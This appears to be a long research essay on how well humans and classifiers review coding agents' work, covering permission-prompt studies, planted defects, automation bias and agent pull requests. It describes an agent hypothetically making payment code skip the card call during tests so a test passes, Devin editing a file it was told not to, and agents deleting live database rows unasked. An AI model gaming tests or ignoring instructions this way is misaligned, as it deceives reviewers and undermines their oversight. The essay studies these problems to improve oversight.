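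Sending back changes that reviewers don't understand works only if they can tell that they haven't understood. They won't send back a wrong change that looks clear. The difficulty of review also depends heavily on the standard. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because no one expects the reviewer to catch every problem. Catching most ordinary bugs is much easier than making sure a payment system has no security holes, because the reviewer has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden in one place.

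### Trying the claim on code

Running code takes little effort, and a good test can replace much of the reading in a review. Guo and colleagues asked six AI models to judge changes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had written for open-source Python projects. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rejected 70% of the bad changes but also 75% of the good ones when it had only an organised summary of the work. With the results of the projects' official tests, it rejected 98% of the bad changes and none of the good ones. The same tests had determined which changes counted as good, so giving the model their results was close to giving it the answers. The experiment still shows that a weak reviewer can judge a much stronger programmer's work when someone has already written the right test.

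Writing the right test is the hard part. When Guo and colleagues had an AI model write tests for each change, 82% of the changes that failed were incorrect, so a failed test was a good reason to reject. But a passed test was very weak evidence that a change was correct, because only 30% of the changes that passed were correct, compared with 26% of all the changes.

Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is also usually easy. If a colleague says that the theatre's fix will discard a second purchase for a different show, the reviewer can test that in a minute. But confirming individual flaws never shows that none are left. Reviewers also don't always act on the flaws they see. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku, a small model, accepted 28 wrong changes at one setting, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

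Reviewers find it much harder to notice that something is missing, because they see only the lines that changed. Of the 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 that Guo and colleagues studied most closely, 101 failed, and 76 of those left out something the task required. In one case, the task was to make a setting in Django, a popular tool for building websites, accept only true and false. The agent added a check in the right place and a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to "true", so the check still let 1 through. Every line of the change looks sensible, so a reviewer has to think of the number 1 unprompted.

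When the AI reviewers saw only the change itself, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of a small set of omissions like this, and the small Llama model caught none. In 15 artificial cases, each made by deleting one branch of logic from a correct change, both models caught every omission once they were told what was missing.

Human reviewers may not share AI models' difficulty in noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found AI models poor at noticing what AI-written clinical notes had left out. But it cites a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. In software, *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that agents find with those that human maintainers fix. Failures to handle a kind of input that the code is supposed to support made up 18% of the bugs that maintainers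 fixed and 8% of those that agents found. Maintainers may learn of many such bugs from users, so this doesn't show that a human reviewer would have noticed them in advance.

### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, largely because they differ on how easy it is to check work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, which would make it workable to delegate almost anything. But Christiano also described one of the main obstacles to checking, the informed oversight problem, which is how an overseer can judge work without knowing what the worker knows.

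Suppose the agent fixing the theatre's double charges can't get its test to pass, so it adds a line that makes the payment code skip the call to the card company whenever a test is running. The agent has seen why the test passes, but the reviewer has no reason to doubt the result unless they find that line.

One remedy is to show the reviewer everything the agent saw and thought. The reference entry *informed oversight* notes that an overseer with access to the worker's thought processes could use all the worker's information, but would need to understand something about how the worker thinks. A coding agent's files and test results are easy to share, but a reviewer could have all of them and still not see why a particular line of encryption code is unsafe. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer that is better informed than any simpler system it judges,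 and asks whether some reasoning that works would always be beyond even large teams of people.

For much everyday code, the reviewer doesn't need to know everything the agent knows. A reviewer who sends the same payment twice on a test copy of the site, connected to the card company's test system, will find the skipped step without reading the agent's reasoning. The informed oversight problem is most serious where no such test exists or the reviewer wouldn't think to run it.

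Often, though, the agent hasn't noticed the problem either. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 cases in which a change to an open-source project introduced a defect that a later change repaired. In one case, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises a "virtual environment" (a self-contained installation of Python), so that it looked for a standard marker file. The change passed review, but 23 days later users reported that it broke for users of conda, a popular tool whose environments lacked that file.

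Patel and colleagues gave agents the original tasks without mentioning the later defects. Across 11 models, agents completed 61% of the tasks on average, but only 15% of attempts both completed the task and avoided the defect. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models, those models fixed it 91% of the time, so the agents could generally write the repair but hadn't seen the need for it. This doesn't show that people do better, because the benchmark consists entirely of defects that human authors and reviewers had missed, half of which went unrepaired for 88 days or more.

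On this benchmark, a reviewer who saw only changes that passed their tests would not have found GPT-5.6 Sol's work any safer than that of Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest model at the original tasks. Qwen3.5-27B completed 18% of those tasks, and two-thirds of its completed changes had the later defect. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84%, and 78% of its completed changes had the defect. This may be partly because stronger agents complete harder tasks, whose pitfalls are harder to foresee.

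Seeing the agent's reasoning wouldn't help a reviewer find a defect that the agent never considered. Asking the agent to try again may not help either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 50 tasks. GPT-5 submitted a wrong change all five times on 19 tasks, Llama 4 on 33, and Gemini on 4. In cases like these, the agents tended to repeat the same mistake.

A human reviewer could still help here without being a better programmer than the agent. Someone who used conda every day might have asked about the marker file straight away, and someone who had worked in the theatre's box office would know that customers often buy tickets for two shows in a row.

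## Experiments on people checking machine-made work

A researcher who plants a known fault in a machine's work can count how many people catch it. This measures yield directly, which most studies of code inspection could not do. It also shows whether people notice problems that nobody has pointed out to them.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest experiment of this kind, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested permission prompts. It measured how often people approve a command they should refuse, which can't be determined from the overall acceptance rate.

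Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

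| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, because they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a handful of doubtful commands a day might do better than these testers, who saw a steady stream of ordinary ones.

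Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared, so the decline may also reflect that people who clicked through quickly reached 50 prompts more often. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

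The study may exaggerate how often developers approve dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had no stake in the code and could reasonably have assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. Anthropic doesn't say how much programming experience they had, and someone who doesn't know what a command does can't judge whether it's dangerous. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether finding out that a command was dangerous would have made them more alert.

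The comparison with the classifier is incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the study. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block. This suggests that the classifier doesn't make work impossible, but it doesn't show whether its blocks are usually right.

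Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default, which is a good reason to want an independent repeat of the study. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if working developers caught four times as many as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half.

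Data from real work show a similar pattern. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

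### Why people reject plans more often than commands

In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people review plans more carefully than permission prompts.

That may be true, but a rejection shows only that the user wanted something different. The engineer at the theatre might reject a plan because it would put the error message in red, or because they realised while reading it that they had asked for the wrong thing. Plans also give people more to disagree with, since a plan to stop double charges involves several choices and a command to list the files in a folder involves almost none. A fairer test of scrutiny would be to plant a serious flaw in a plan and count how many people notice it.

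A survey suggests that many rejections happen because the agent's work isn't what the user wanted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Users know best what they meant, so they are well placed to catch these problems even if they couldn't find a bug in the code.

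Checking an agent's plan doesn't replace checking its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But a sensible plan to remove duplicate payments, for example, doesn't show whether the agent will connect to the test database or the real one.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70%) than those who hadn't (43%),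 even after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. These habits are self-reported, but the results give little reason to think that warnings alone would make anyone read prompts more carefully.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that skips prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts disabled. The 97% approval rate excludes the commands these users never saw.

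### Planted defects in an agent's code

A defect in finished code usually doesn't look alarming on its own, as a dangerous command can, so a reviewer has to work out what the code should do and notice that it does something else. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each person did six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a single function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks didn't catch in the other two.

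One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A team that asked reviewers how sure they were would therefore learn little about whether the code was right.

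Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

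People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair rather than checking, a problem that also affects the logs from the programming course. Still, participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded.

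Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of this rise, but learning what they had missed is also a plausible cause. A reviewer at work may not hear about a missed defect for months.

A visible failure might also make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Across the experiment, participants caught about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already seen a failure in that round, so this pattern needs a larger test.

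These conditions helped the reviewers in some ways. Each task involved a single function, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. But many of the participants were less skilled than professional reviewers.

Better displays of an agent's work may save time without helping people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve supervised attempts ended with a wrong answer.

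The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people who tried it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A clear account of the steps can therefore reassure people without helping them notice a mistake in them.

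### Complex code and the AI label

Reviewers could refuse code they find hard, as some of Wentworth's critics suggest, or give it the benefit of the doubt. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested which they do. The study asked 385 participants to review a change that included a suggested revision, a small edit proposed in answer to a reviewer's comment. On GitHub, a person can accept such an edit with one click.

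The experiment varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the suggestion to a human or an AI. Some suggestions were correct and some weren't. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and complexity did not clearly matter more for one label than for the other.

This is evidence against the hope that reviewers will send back code they can't follow. The theatre's engineer might reject an obviously wrong edit to a ten-line function but accept the same mistake in a complicated payment routine. The finding also suggests that simplifying code would improve review more than labelling it as AI-written.

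A larger experiment found no effect of the AI label either. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each review, the code was randomly labeled as written with or without AI, and by a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, and the result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one found earlier at a Chinese technology company. The same code got lower ratings for quality, readability and security when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work.

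Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, which may be why the label didn't bother them. Some may not have noticed it. The experiment also measured people's opinions of the code rather than how many of its planted bugs they found. But three of the four pieces contained bugs, and some engineers left no comments on them, so the researchers began requiring at least one.

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter than these results suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. People may overestimate their own strictness, but the survey also covered a different situation from the experiments. Butler's labels described a human author who had used AI as a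 tool, while Rahman and colleagues asked about changes written largely by an AI, which reviewers might well trust less.

### Whether other people can maintain the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other programmers to understand and change. The study had two phases and 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a recipe website, some with AI help and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the finished code to 75 other participants, who had to extend it without AI.

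Newcomers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the two groups' final code didn't differ significantly either.

The experiment found no sign that AI help makes code harder to maintain, but it could have missed a real effect. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. About half of all participants worked with interruptions, so many of the times are people's own estimates. People in the first phase mostly worked with or without AI as they preferred, and those without AI tended to know Java, the language the website was written in, better. That difference would, if anything, have made the AI-assisted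 code look worse.

The larger problem is that the data come from late 2024, when participants mostly used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT to help them write code. The researchers did not see anyone hand a whole task to an agent. The typical AI-assisted solution added 123 lines, and a programmer had guided the work. That may not be true of a 3,000-line change that an agent wrote overnight.

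Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who don't understand unfamiliar code generally fail when they try to change it, which shows them that they didn't understand it. A reviewer who approves a change that has passed its tests gets no such signal and can go on believing they understood the change.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and to check less as a result. It leads people to accept the system's incorrect output or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

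An experiment in code review showed signs of the second kind. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 experienced programmers to review small programs containing planted problems. In some cases, the programmers started from a review written by GPT-4, now a very old model. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and concentrated on the places it had pointed to. They found more minor problems than those who started without a review, but no more serious ones.

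In another condition, the reviewers received comments that correctly identified every planted problem, but they still saved no time because they had to check each comment. Today's automated reviewers are far better than GPT-4 was, but the improvement doesn't make people more likely to look at lines the tool didn't flag.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people change their answer to follow wrong advice from an AI, in a task unrelated to code. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%.

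The pull toward the machine's answer can be much stronger when a question is hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which an AI had low confidence. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its wrong answer more often than not, although some would probably have made the same mistake unaided. Unlike the cadets, reviewers of agents' code rarely get to form their own view first, because their job is to read the agent's solution.

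Automation bias is likely to get worse as agents make fewer mistakes, because each good result gives people a reason to check the next one less. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Checking less can be reasonable when serious flaws are rare. Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes and always finds a serious flaw if there is one. If one change in five has such a flaw, the reviewer finds one for every 100 minutes of work. If one in 200 does, finding one takes about 67 hours. Few managers would pay for that on a page of theatre opening times, though they might for the payment system. The danger is that reviewers who come to trust the agent on opening times will also trust it on payments, where it may be less reliable and a mistake does much more harm.

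### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It doesn't depend on trusting a machine, and they have found it in airport baggage screening and the reading of medical images.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students looked at pictures of white blood cells and said which were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but wrongly called a larger share of healthy cells cancerous.

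This suggests that the students hadn't simply stopped looking. When a picture is unclear and nine in ten cells are healthy, guessing "healthy" keeps the total number of errors down. But it is a bad policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with cancer or a command that empties a payments database.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers took the majority verdict of seven students at 10% prevalence, the group missed more cancerous cells than a typical individual. If each person is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong. In code review, by contrast, one objection is often enough to hold up a change. Two reviewers who each missed 51% of defects independently would both miss only 26%. But if both expect the change to be fine, they will tend to miss the same doubtful cases, and the second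 reviewer will catch fewer of the defects the first one missed.

As agents make fewer mistakes, bad changes become rarer, so reviewers should miss a larger share of them. The total number that gets through can still fall, as in the earlier example of escaped defects. The dangerous command in Anthropic's study was much rarer than 10%, especially for testers who had already seen 50 ordinary prompts. Their 5% success rate fits the low-prevalence effect and fatigue equally well. An experiment could separate the two by keeping sessions the same length and varying the number of dangerous commands.

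It is also uncertain how well results from pictures apply to code. Judging a cell takes one quick decision, while a code reviewer can run the program, ask questions and return to it later. The effect seems more likely to carry over to permission prompts, which people answer quickly with a yes or no, than to a careful reading of a long change.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in practice images with known answers and gave people feedback on them. When half of the practice images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous images among those that needed labels. A software team could mix known bad changes into its review queue and tell reviewers immediately when they missed one. Reviewers would spend some time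 on fake defects and probably raise more false alarms, so this would make most sense for code where a single missed defect could do serious damage.

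## Agent pull requests in open-source projects

In the experiments above, reviewers knew they were in a study and had no stake in the code. Open-source maintainers, who decide what enters a project's shared code, have to deal with the consequences of whatever they merge. GitHub keeps a public record of each pull request, with its comments, revisions and outcome. Nobody planted defects in these pull requests, so the record can't be used to calculate a yield, but it shows how people handle agents' work when the outcome matters to them.

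### The AIDev dataset

Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of agent-written pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests. The larger version in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects and ends on 1 August 2025. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests that also includes comments, reviews and the edits. These come from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks.

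The AIDev dataset covers OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Codex only launched in May 2025 but wrote 90% of the pull requests in the dataset's first version and about two-thirds of those in the subset. An average across all agents in AIDev therefore mostly reflects Codex in its first few months.

AIDev identifies agents' pull requests from traces the agents leave. Devin has its own GitHub account, Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the branch name, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". If a developer renames the branch or deletes the line, the change looks human-written. The human comparison groups therefore probably include some agent work, which would make agent and human pull requests look more alike than they are.

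Studies that miss unmarked agent changes could also report distorted merge rates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that sets up servers and networks, projects merged 87.4% of "silent" agent changes and 76.3% of "disclosed" ones.

### Size and description

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) is the largest comparison of the size of agent and human pull requests, covering 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones. The human pull requests were generally larger. In a randomly chosen pair, the human one would alter more lines than the agent one about two-thirds of the time. The gap was wider for the number of files touched and lines deleted.

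But AIDev's human changes come from projects with at least 500 stars, while the agent changes in its subset come from projects with more than 100, so the gap may be due more to the projects than to who wrote the code. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, avoided this problem by drawing 2,275 merged agent changes and as many human ones from the same Python projects and periods. They found no significant difference in lines changed and only a tiny one in files touched.

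Agents' descriptions match their code about as well as people's do. Ogenrwot and Businge used two language models to score how closely each description matched the edits in meaning. The median scores were 0.94 and 0.83 for agents, and 0.93 and 0.81 for people. These scores don't measure whether a description leaves out a detail the reviewer needs. For example, a summary of the theatre's fix could score highly without mentioning that the fix blocks a second purchase within a minute.

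Agents' descriptions can also be much longer. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code changes with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it. The median description was 355 words with Claude Code and 56 without. Longer descriptions give reviewers more help, but the worry about authors' notes at Cisco applies here too.

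### How the agents differ

The table gives merge rates from three studies. Li and colleagues analyzed 7,122 agent changes in popular projects, and *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) used the whole AIDev subset. The third study is by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues. The last column compares the size of merged agent changes with that of human ones.

| Agent | Li and colleagues, to June 2025 | Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, to August 2025 | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, to November 2025, adjusted for project | Lines changed, compared with human changes (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
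|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65% | 83% | 74% | Very slightly fewer |
| Claude Code | 53% | 59% | 84% | More |
| Cursor | 51% | 65% | 64% | No clear difference |
| Devin | 49% | 54% | 43% | More |
| Copilot | 38% | 43% | 60% | Fewer |

Li and colleagues found that 77% of human changes were merged, a higher rate than for any agent. In the comparison that held the developer and project fixed, 84% of Claude Code's changes were merged, compared with 91% of human changes.

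The ranking of agents depends heavily on which projects people use them in. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, projects merged 90% of Codex's changes and 76% of Claude Code's. After the researchers adjusted for differences between projects, Claude Code ranked higher, though the difference could be due to chance. Codex's high raw rate is apparently due in large part to projects that merge most of the changes they receive.

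The size differences are modest, and the Claude Code sample is small, with at most 166 merged changes. But the same-developer comparison shows a difference in the same direction. Claude Code's changes added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the developers' other changes, and 40% served more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the others. A change that fixes a bug, tidies the surrounding code and adds tests gives a reviewer three things to check.

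### Whether changes grow as agents improve

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also provide the closest available test of whether agents' changes get larger over time. They divided the time between each project's first and latest agent change into four equal periods. The size of merged agent changes barely differed from one period to the next. The paper describes a slight rise followed by a slight fall, but its effect sizes appear to show the reverse, so the direction of the trend is unclear.

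Each of these quarters is a fourth of the time a project used agents, so it lasts two weeks for a project that used them for eight weeks and two months for one that used them for eight months. One project's first quarter may come after another's last. The test therefore shows what happens as a project gets used to agents, which is only loosely related to what happens as the agents improve. It also leaves out any larger changes that agents may have attempted and maintainers rejected, because it covers only accepted changes.

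The study tracked each agent's merge rate over the whole period in which projects used it. The rate rose for Claude Code and Copilot, fell for Codex and Cursor, and showed no consistent trend for Devin. The study didn't track pull request size in this way.

By contrast, Faros AI's customers saw their code changes grow larger as they used more AI. The stable sizes in 2025 are also weak evidence about today's agents, because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025. At METR's estimated rate of growth, the length of task that agents can handle has risen about tenfold since then.

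### Who reviews the changes

Agents' changes go unreviewed no more often than people's, judging by recorded reviews. Li and colleagues found no recorded review for 58% of agent changes and 75% of human ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared the two within the same projects and also found that agent changes had a recorded review slightly more often, in 71% of cases.

Of the agent changes that were reviewed, 58% were reviewed only by other AI tools, so about 30% of all agent changes had a recorded review by a person. Even then, about a quarter of people's comments were instructions to an agent. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so the share that a person looked at is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

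The developer who requested an agent's change was often the only person who had to approve it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged the change in 78% of merged agent changes and 58% of merged human ones. Codex and Claude Code usually submit through the developer's own account. That developer may have read the code carefully before merging it, and knows best what it was meant to do. But if the request contained a mistaken assumption, they probably still hold it when they review the code.

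### Instant merges and long exchanges

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 28% of 33,707 agent pull requests were merged within a minute of submission. These merges altered a median of 68 lines. Reading that many would take about 20 minutes at 200 lines an hour, so either someone had read the code before submitting it or nobody read it properly before merging it.

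Nearly all of these were Codex's. Its instant-merge rate was 43%, compared with 3% for Claude Code, 1% for Devin and 0.1% for Copilot. Part of this gap comes from how the tools work. Copilot opens its pull request when it starts a task and typically needs about 13 minutes to finish, so an instant merge is almost impossible. Codex's work was also often low-risk. In Li and colleagues' sample, 21% of its changes were to documentation, compared with 8% of human changes.

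Other changes, at the opposite extreme, take a lot of discussion. Copilot wrote about 15% of the changes in the AIDev subset, but those changes drew 57% of the comments from people, according to counts by Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues. Codex wrote about 65% of the changes, and they drew 13% of the comments.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe some of these exchanges. A maintainer of the Instructor project told Devin not to edit a particular file. Devin's next version still edited it, so the maintainer had to ask again before eventually merging the change. In another project, Kiln, a Codex change went unmerged for about five weeks before the developer gave up on it, writing that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot".

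Dao and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that agents do well on narrow tasks but frequently fail once reviewers ask for revisions. Projects accepted 69% of the changes that weren't merged instantly. Of the 2,364 changes with human feedback that the researchers examined, only 3.8% ended in what they call ghosting, where the project rejected the change and no new edit came for more than 14 days after the feedback. That definition leaves out agents that kept sending back wrong revisions, which the researchers didn't count, so failed exchanges are probably more common than 3.8%.

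The size of a change helps predict which changes will take the most effort to review. Dao and colleagues built a model to predict which fifth of changes would attract the most reviews and comments. Given one change from that fifth and one from the rest, the model ranked them correctly 96% of the time, compared with 93% using size alone. On projects the model hadn't seen before, its accuracy fell to 83%, and that of size alone fell to 65%. A maintainer could use size as a first filter, but it can miss small changes that lead to long discussions.

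### Merged without revision

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read through 364 merged agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 288 of them (79%), they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made a correction. The code may have been good, or nobody may have looked closely enough to find its problems.

The overall figure depends heavily on Codex, which accounted for 165 of those 288 changes. Only one of its 167 merged changes showed a visible correction. The share without revision was 62% for the other four agents together and 22% for Copilot.

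The study has no human comparison group, but Watanabe, Li and colleagues compared Claude Code changes with the same developers' other changes. They counted a change as unrevised if it was merged with a single commit (a saved set of edits). By that stricter measure, 55% of merged Claude Code changes were unrevised, against 59% of the others. Merging without revision is evidently common in open source, whoever wrote the code, and could reflect good code or shallow review in both groups.

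Of the Claude Code changes that people revised, 48% had a bug fixed during revision. Given the share that was revised, this implies that about a fifth of all merged Claude Code changes had a bug fixed before merging. Someone was evidently checking the work, though the agent itself may have made some of the fixes.

Records of rejected changes seldom show a person finding a subtle flaw by reading the code. Peralta and colleagues also examined 353 rejected changes. In 36% there was a clear technical failure, such as a failed test or a comment that the code didn't work, and automated tests would have caught some of these. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work or going inactive, and the remaining 33% had no visible explanation. Among the 92 rejected Claude Code changes in the other study, 64% had no explanation, and the most common stated reason was that someone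 had solved the problem another way.

What happened to the code after the merge would be better evidence. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for later edits whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. In all four quarters, a slightly smaller share of agent changes than human changes led to such repairs. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was negligible in size. This suggests that merged agent code broke about as often as merged human code.

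The method can only find defects that someone has noticed and repaired. The earlier collection of delayed defects showed that this can take months, and many agent changes in this study were only a few months old when data collection ended. The comparison with human code is still useful because the same problem affects both groups, but it doesn't measure how many defects either group contained.

Agent-written code seems to need more rewriting than human-written code. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025 and measured churn, which is how much of the merged code was later changed or removed. Churn was higher for agent-written code. One possible explanation is that reviewers approved code that wasn't good enough. Another is that agents' work was concentrated in projects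 with few stars, which may be new and still changing direction, so even good code gets rewritten.

Duplicated code is the clearest example of a problem that reviewers overlook. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents wrote significantly more redundant code than people did, often repeating logic that the project already had. Reviewers still responded more neutrally or positively to agents' changes than to people's. The study covers a single Python project, so the size of the effect may not generalise. A newer test, *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), suggests that the problem has persisted. It gave agents a series of requests in the same project. They nearly always looked at the relevant code they had written earlier, but their rate of reusing it fell from 84% to 69% as the requests went on.

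Suppose the theatre's website already has a function that calculates refunds, and an agent writes a second one for season tickets. Both work and pass their tests, so the reviewer of the second function has no bug to catch. A year later the theatre changes its refund policy and an engineer updates only the first function, so season-ticket holders keep getting the old amount.

On this evidence, shallow review probably isn't the main reason so many agent changes are merged unrevised. Many were small or low-risk, and those that projects accepted don't seem to have caused more known bugs than human changes did. But reviewers do seem to look less closely at how the new code fits with the rest of the project than at whether it works.

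### Pointing outside the change

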